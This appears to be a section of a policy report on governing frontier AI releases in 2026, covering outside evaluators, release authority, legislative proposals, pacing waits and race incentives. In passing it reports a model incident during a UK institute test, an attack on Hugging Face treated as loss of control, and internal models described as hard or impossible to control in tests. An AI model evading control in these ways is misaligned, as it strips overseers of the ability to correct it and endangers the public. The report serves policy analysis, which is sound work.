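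METR's reviews give Westover some support, because METR twice found Anthropic's arguments inadequate, with no automatic consequence. But Anthropic had written down its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to find a miscounted survey answer, the kind of scrutiny Buhl and colleagues hoped safety cases would allow. Outside review will face a more serious test when a reviewer disagrees with the conclusion as well as the arguments.

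### Short access before release

Outsiders often have access to a model for only a short time before its release. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and could read the model's reasoning. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview one employee. METR (2026) also had ten business days with Opus 5.5 and gave the model five tasks. Anthropic did not pay METR for either evaluation. METR wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text.

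Both evaluations mainly examined a model's ability to speed up AI research. For Opus 5.5, METR did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment. A reader who sees METR's name in a system card could easily assume it had done both.

According to its June progress report (2026), METR therefore prefers to assess a whole company periodically instead of reviewing single models at release. It piloted this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the misalignment risks of agents that the four companies used internally. Periodic assessment covers models that never reach the public, and reviewers don't have to finish in the last two weeks before a launch.

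### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also test companies' models before release. Governments fund them, so they don't depend on the industry for money, and their staff can have national security expertise that a private evaluator lacks. In 2025 the American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day of hearing about them. But neither institute began with a legal power to demand access to a model, so what they can test depends largely on what a company agrees to show them.

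The incident during the British institute's test of Mythos 5 shows both the value and the danger of outside testing. The model was running without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute published its own account on August 4, and Anthropic published its assessment on October 23, alongside another independent report, so outsiders didn't have to rely on the developer's version. But the incident happened during the institute's own test, so an evaluator handling a model with its safeguards removed needs containment as good as the developer's.

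### More access, less to publish

Giving an evaluator more confidential material may limit what it can tell the public. METR's October review of the misalignment argument relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing. METR saw somewhat more for its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), when Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and other material.

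The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for it, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

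That is a reasonable compromise, since publishing the details of how AI speeds up research might speed it up elsewhere. But while readers of the October review could compare METR's reasoning with the public version of Anthropic's report, readers of the later assessment mostly have to trust METR, which makes its independence more important.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, a team of outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this whether or not other companies did the same, and named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before Anthropic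 announced its new arrangements, and expect later reviews to have different terms.

Embedded evaluators could fix some of the weaknesses of short reviews. They could follow a model through training, see how staff respond to an alert and notice when a safeguard has stopped working. Preparing material for outsiders has already led Anthropic to find the break-in that it had missed in its first search.

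SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

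METR's published criticisms of Anthropic make it hard to dismiss as a friendly reviewer, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to stay still has a reason to avoid open conflict with it. There are also few experts with no connection to the industry. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), which supports having governments verify what AI companies disclose, one of the paper's writers had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

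| Form of review | Access | Independence | Power to publish | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Ten business days, plus information from Anthropic | Unpaid, but Anthropic decides what to share | Anthropic could edit; METR approved the final text | Narrow focus on AI research |
| METR's October review of the misalignment argument | Anthropic's internal risk report | Same dependence on Anthropic | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither | No independent check of the underlying data |
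| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic | Extensive internal data | Same dependence on Anthropic | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | Most of the key evidence is secret |
| Government institutes | Tests of models before release, sometimes without safeguards | Public funding | The British institute published its own incident report | Access depends largely on companies' cooperation |
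| Embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes | Continuing and similar to an employee's | The company can end the arrangement | The role includes reporting incidents | Daily contact may make evaluators less critical |

Amodei models embedded evaluators on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal authority, but they may still defer too much to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its supervision of banks. Beim found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks, including some whose offices they shared.

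## Who may stop a release

An outside reviewer can call a safety case inadequate, but the company that built the model can still release it unless someone with the authority to stop the release does so. At present, that person is usually inside the company.

### Inside the company

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff whom OpenAI's leaders appoint, examines the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that the Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it.

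One person can therefore overrule the advisers and release a model, whereas under OpenAI's September guidelines any one of several leaders can veto a training run. The committee's power also depends on whether it hears about a problem in time. Astra went on sale two days after OpenAI declared it Critical, so a director who waited for the formal finding would have had only two days to question it.

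At Anthropic, the 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows who has power over those people. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days.

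Public investors can't force or prevent a release as long as the founders stay united. The trustees are more independent, since they aren't allowed to directly own Anthropic stock, but they don't vote on releases either. If they thought a model was too dangerous, they could replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive, but this would take much longer than a launch.

Companies sometimes pause their own releases. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve. But the people who paused the releases can resume them without approval from anyone outside the company.

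### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest law in force. The EU's Code of Practice lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company that signs the Code promises to assess each risk, to report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and to go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties apply to every company that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

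California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. New York's legislature originally voted to prohibit the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that prohibition.

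Neither state can stop a release on safety grounds under these laws. Suppose a company writes a lenient framework, finds that its new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, reports this honestly and releases the model anyway. It has probably complied with California's law. If someone then uses the model in an attack, a court might hold the company liable, but only after the harm has happened. An official with the power to block releases could intervene after the report and before the release.

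It is still worth requiring companies to publish their reasoning, so that outsiders can check it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports the state laws but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

US practice seems to differ from the formal rules. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety in January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a new order, signed on June 2, 2026, that set up a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. Yet *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), states that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the government already blocks releases, but without published standards or a clear way to appeal.

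### Seven proposals

Several companies, politicians and advocacy groups want to replace these arrangements with something more definite.

- Anthropic published its plan in June 2026, alongside proposals on the economy.
- OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework.
- Republican and Democratic members of the House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925.
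- ARI released its plan in August.
- Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29.
- Anthropic's chief executive set out five principles for a federal law on November 30 (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).
- On the same day Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact.

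The table compares them as of early December 2026. Operations are the arithmetic calculations a computer performs while training a model.

| Proposal | Systems covered | Tests and testers | Who could block, and at what stage | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's plan | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Developer tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and automated-research risks; an independent evaluator reviews the results | Government, at deployment | Proposal |
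| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models | Evaluations of severe risks; third-party audits | Government as a customer, through conditions on its purchases | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Yearly independent audits of large developers; continuing outside assessment of the largest | Secretary of Commerce, during development, internal use or release | Bill; no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September |
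| ARI's plan | Models above 10²⁶ operations, from developers spending at least $100 million a year on training | Five areas of risk, including loss of control; government examiners, perhaps joined later by private ones | Senior officials and then courts, during development, internal use or release | Proposal |
| White House accord | Frontier models of the six companies | Abilities and alignment; internal team and outside auditor | Only the company; a board committee oversees the work | Signed, voluntary |
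| Amodei's principles | Companies at or near the frontier | Company risk assessments; compulsory tests by agencies or licensed outsiders; embedded evaluators | Government, during training, internal use or release | Proposal |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled | Independent checks | No blocking power proposed yet | Planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

The FRONTIER Act has gone furthest towards becoming law, but its prospects are uncertain. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that the full House had voted on none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January has to start again.

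### Small developers

A common objection to such laws is that large companies can afford to comply and small ones can't. The thresholds in these proposals mostly avoid this problem. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. Few small companies could pay for the training but not for the paperwork.

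By the same calculation, training at Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cost $14 million, which a start-up might well spend. Anthropic's rules therefore apply only to companies that also have large revenue or research spending. The FRONTIER Act sets no minimum revenue for its basic duties, which are to publish reports on models and disclose incidents. This keeps rich companies that have nothing to sell yet from escaping those duties, but the duties could also apply to smaller developers as training gets cheaper.

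ARI acknowledges that better training methods may let developers match today's frontier models with far fewer operations. The regulator would then have to either lower the threshold, which would bring in smaller companies, or leave some capable models outside the rules. ARI wants the regulator to eventually define frontier models by what they can do, but that requires reliable tests of ability.

### Who would do the testing

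Most of the proposals also assume that someone can measure the risk well enough to decide. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, argues that the duties listed in the blueprint form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The most important measures, including severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and conditions on government purchases, depend on earlier steps. For example, an official can't refuse to buy a model for failing an audit until auditors know what counts as failing.

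*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that each company should set up under the White House accord. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor independently assesses it, and a board committee oversees them all. On December 3 the White House announced the first deadlines. The companies must hire their auditors by December 31 but don't need minimum internal standards until January 31, so for the first month an auditor may have no agreed standard to apply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

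The accord's bigger weakness is that it is voluntary, so a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have signed it, but Microsoft and Amazon have not. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord could still do some good, because a board that has received a critical audit can't easily claim ignorance later.

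ARI would have government employees do the testing from the start, because it sees no healthy market of independent private auditors yet. They would check whether a company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough. If private auditors later become competent, each company could choose one and the government would assign another, which would give auditors less incentive to please the client. ARI expects that government could maintain the expertise but probably couldn't find enough staff to keep up as the number of developers and models grows.

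### Who has to prove what

Proposals to let a government block a model differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, internal use or release only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the government would have to justify the order at a hearing. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

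This power is strong but applies only in narrow circumstances. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, which the Act requires companies to report within 72 hours. But the known damage was far below the catastrophic level, so to use the power, the Secretary would have needed evidence that something much worse was about to happen. That evidence would be hard to get because the bill gives the new office no money and no power to demand documents. Only the outside assessors of the largest developers, about five companies, would have to alert the Secretary to an imminent danger.

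But the Act would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. This would replace the informal blocking that ARI describes with a process that companies could challenge. The Act would also override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports, including California's and New York's. Amodei and ARI both want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's further view that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

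The emergency orders ARI proposes would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI also wants every company's safety framework to state when the company must stop. It wants work on a model to halt while people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate.

METR's October review agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's case for it inadequate. Anthropic's models would stay in use under the FRONTIER Act, because the government has to prove danger. Under ARI's rule, a dispute about safeguards is enough to stop work, so Anthropic might have had to suspend some of its models. ARI's rule is safer when a model really is dangerous, but it could stop harmless models for months because evaluators don't yet have methods to settle such disputes.

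Anthropic's June plan calls for government power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, with fines that depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. This is weaker than the rule in aviation, where a regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Under a power to block, a company can release a model unless the government acts. The plan also concentrates on deployment, which would have been too late for the incidents during OpenAI's internal tests.

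Amodei's November principles go further. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step, but only through a defined procedure that ruled out arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this power but doubts any procedure can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would still rather leave those judgements to the government than to companies assessing their own products.

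The Manchester Compact is the least developed of the seven. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). International rules could apply to companies that no single country regulates, but Britain would first have to persuade the rest of the G20, and each government would then need a law to enforce them.

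### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's most novel proposal is a legally required waiting period, meant to slow recursive self-improvement, before a company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that 14 days is much less than Amodei recommends for everyone. The 14-day wait is about as long as the ten business days METR had with Anthropic's recent models, so it allows time for one short outside review but not much work on what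 the review finds.

A 60-day wait delays progress by less than 60 days, because researchers carry on with the older model. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of W days, the company does work that would have taken W/s days with the new model, so it loses

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Research speed with the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
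|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Four times as fast | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The wait barely slows development if the new model hardly helps with it, and slows it most when AI is speeding up its own development fastest. This is useful in a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a fixed delay to every release would not have this effect.

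Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a much more detailed model. The group estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the middle values of wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

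A company might release many small upgrades and argue that none is "significantly" more capable. Enforcing the rule would therefore require an agreed measure of general ability, such as the one OpenAI has proposed for its capability limits. An inspector would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is often difficult because a tool that finds flaws in training data, for example, can serve both.

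Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A company can therefore lose some of its lead by delaying without slowing the technology much.

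Some critics find all of this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres per hour while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If Anthropic were six model generations away from a dangerous system, the waits would add 84 days in total, even if all work stopped during each one. That would be enough only if researchers were already very close to knowing how to control such a system.

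Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects instead that nobody has worked out what "pacing" means or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it soon anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version unless someone develops a better one first. The waiting period is at least specific enough to criticise. Amodei's fifth principle would block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety, but it does not yet specify those levels or how to measure the gains.

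### Prohibition and an international halt

Others want to stop the most dangerous work instead of slowing it down. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do so safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research.

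The statement puts the burden of proof on the developers, and there is a good argument for this. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but people might not recover from losing control of a superintelligence, so a rule that lets companies continue until someone demonstrates the danger could fail when it matters most. The current evidence falls far short of the statement's condition, since even the companies' own safety reports don't convince their reviewers.

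The statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or when a model counts as superintelligence. Companies improve their models in steps, and one might reach superintelligence without any single step appearing to break the ban. Governments would need a limit they could check before anyone built the system.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president, Nate Soares, led the 2015 work on corrigibility, has proposed such a limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and keep large groups of AI chips where inspectors could monitor them. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes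 violations harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

MIRI argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and that a country acting alone would only let another take the lead. Limiting chips is also more practical than judging models, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. An agreement to limit chips wouldn't need a reliable test of a model's intentions.

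The ban would be highly restrictive. By the earlier calculation, a run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million, so the ban would affect many small developers as well as the largest companies. MIRI acknowledges that more efficient training could make the limit too loose, and that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Leicht doubts pauses because developers might have to resume later from a worse position.

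Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about how long the safety work will take. Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A few months of caution would fit within that lead, but Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, and only an agreement with China could provide that much time.

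Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause development. According to Scientific American, the company cited treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. It said the leading AI companies would have to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed down. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm that a data centre full of permitted chips was not training a forbidden model than to count missiles.

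## Commercial pressure on the decision

In most places a company can still decide for itself how long to spend checking a model. Waiting costs money and may let a rival get ahead. A company may therefore release a model that it isn't sure people can control, even if its leaders would like the whole industry to slow down.

### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

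A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, is 0 if the teams don't mind who wins and 1 if they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams settle at the level of safety where the gain equals the loss:

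s = µ/(en)

With µ = 2, e = 1 and five teams, the safety level s is 2/(1 × 5) = 0.4, so the chance of a disaster is 60%. If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. Every team would prefer a safer race, but a team that takes more precautions on its own loses more by falling behind than it gains in safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. The table applies their formulas with µ = 2.

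| Race | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra rivals make this race more dangerous. Less obviously, openness about capability can also do harm, because a leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks to stay in front. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores over time, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes as an attempt to establish a common measure of progress. If the race model is right, publishing these scores could make a close race worse. But companies that want to agree on limits need some such measure. They also need to know what precautions their rivals are taking, which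 the model doesn't examine.

The model assumes that only the first AI counts and that precautions only slow a team down. Neither assumption fits today's companies well. They sell competing models, and the second-best model still earns money. Safety work can also improve the product. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, an advance in alignment that was key to training early AI assistants. The first assumption could become more realistic, though, if automated research lets a company turn a small lead into a large one.

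### Two companies and one decision

A simpler example separates the commercial problem from the question of who builds the first powerful AI. Two companies each have a new model, and each can either finish its safety checks or release the model early. The table shows what one company earns, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival finishes its checks | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company finishes its checks | 5 | 1 |
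| Company releases early | 7 | 3 |

If the rival finishes its checks, the company earns 7 by releasing early and 5 by finishing its own checks. If the rival releases early, the company earns 3 by doing the same and 1 by finishing its checks. Releasing early earns 2 more in either case, so both companies do it and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 5 each if both had finished their checks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' real situation as one.

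A penalty of more than 2 for releasing early makes waiting the better choice. With a penalty of 3, early release earns 4 or 0, and waiting earns 5 or 1. The penalty works only if someone can verify who finished the checks. If inspectors catch half of early releases, the penalty has to be above 4, and if they catch one in five, it has to be above 10.

Companies release models repeatedly, so they might cooperate even without a penalty. Suppose the rival waits as long as the company does, but releases early in every round after the company first does so. By releasing early, the company gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so waiting is better if it expects more than one further round. Waiting is not better if the company thinks the next model could decide the race.

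The payoffs leave out harm to everyone else. An early release that cost the public 100 would look just as profitable to the company.

Pachocki describes a similar conflict at OpenAI, where he works. The company is concentrating its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". But he says this doesn't mean researchers collectively should greatly accelerate such research. He also thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

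The example also explains why companies might ask for rules that bind them, since a rule that works would raise each company's earnings from 3 to 5. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has a less flattering explanation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote him calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. Both explanations could be true. Exempting small developers, as most proposals in Washington do, weakens Sacks's objection but doesn't remove it.

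Companies could also try to reach an agreement themselves. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on them to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. The five lawmakers, from New York, Illinois and California, did not propose a penalty for breaking it.

### What caution cost in 2026

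The clearest figure is for OpenAI's new monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't said how much of its computing it monitors. If it monitored half, monitoring would add about 10% to its total computing.

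OpenAI could have earned money with that computing power. In September, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The company doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure, so it has strong reasons to use its computers for work that brings in revenue.

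The effect of lost time is less clear. OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and in November it described its pause in training and evaluation as harmful to its competitive position. It gave no figure for either.

OpenAI's own data suggest that restricting one model may disrupt the company's work less than it seems. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the August 7 restrictions on Astra, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power and that the total fell by about 2%. Shifting computing power to other models makes a restriction less disruptive for the company,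 but it also means that the restriction does less to slow AI development as a whole.

Both companies' safety rules also take competition into account. Axios reports that Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by considering what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures while the others continued. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed. It must also announce the adjustment and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm. Even with those conditions, a company can lower its standards because a rival released a system early.

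### Delays that companies took alone

In the two-company example, neither company waits on its own. Axios likewise reported on July 30 that no company could risk slowing down alone. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but its closest rival, Anthropic, didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held.

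Anthropic also acted alone when it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company did so mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

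These delays show that the example's payoffs are too simple, though they don't refute it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had good reason to fear that another breach would hurt it more than losing two weeks of training. If a company expects to lose more than 2 from an accident, it will finish its checks whatever its rival does. This incentive protects the public only from accidents that would also hurt the company. And a delay in pretraining, unlike a delayed launch, doesn't immediately keep a product off the market.

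Investors' response is harder to judge. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it paused in August, and Anthropic's had been trading for less than two weeks when Amodei disclosed the delay on November 30. There seems to be no published figure for the effect on Anthropic's share price. The price change on November 30 would also be hard to interpret, because Amodei and OpenAI both proposed new limits on AI that day.

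Anthropic went public two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown, so talk of caution evidently doesn't scare off all investors. A share price that held up after a long, expensive delay would be much better evidence that investors tolerate caution. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, considered OpenAI's slowdown genuine but told Axios that its length and strength would depend partly on market pressure.

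### What the staff think

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They gave intense competitive pressure as a reason a company would struggle to slow down alone, according to the text reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

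An early copy of the list, in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter were anonymous. Amodei and Pachocki both signed, and their companies endorsed the letter, so signing was hardly an act of defiance. The signatures mainly show that many employees and some of their bosses agree that competition makes it hard to slow down.

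The disagreement within the companies became clearer in November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models, which had become difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff, including researchers, also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

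Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they can't establish how many employees are worried. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or more than half, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Still, these sources know about models that outsiders can't examine. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

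One option under discussion is to deploy the strongest models only internally. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the company would keep competing. It would give up some sales while still using the model to build the next one, with less outside scrutiny. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the attack on Hugging Face supports this.

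Employees who disagree can also leave. The Next Web cites a series of departures from OpenAI's safety teams, including those of its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. If people leave because they doubt the company is cautious enough, fewer sceptics remain to object to the next release.

### How fast each side is moving

The available figures don't show whether companies are improving their models faster than they are getting better at controlling them.

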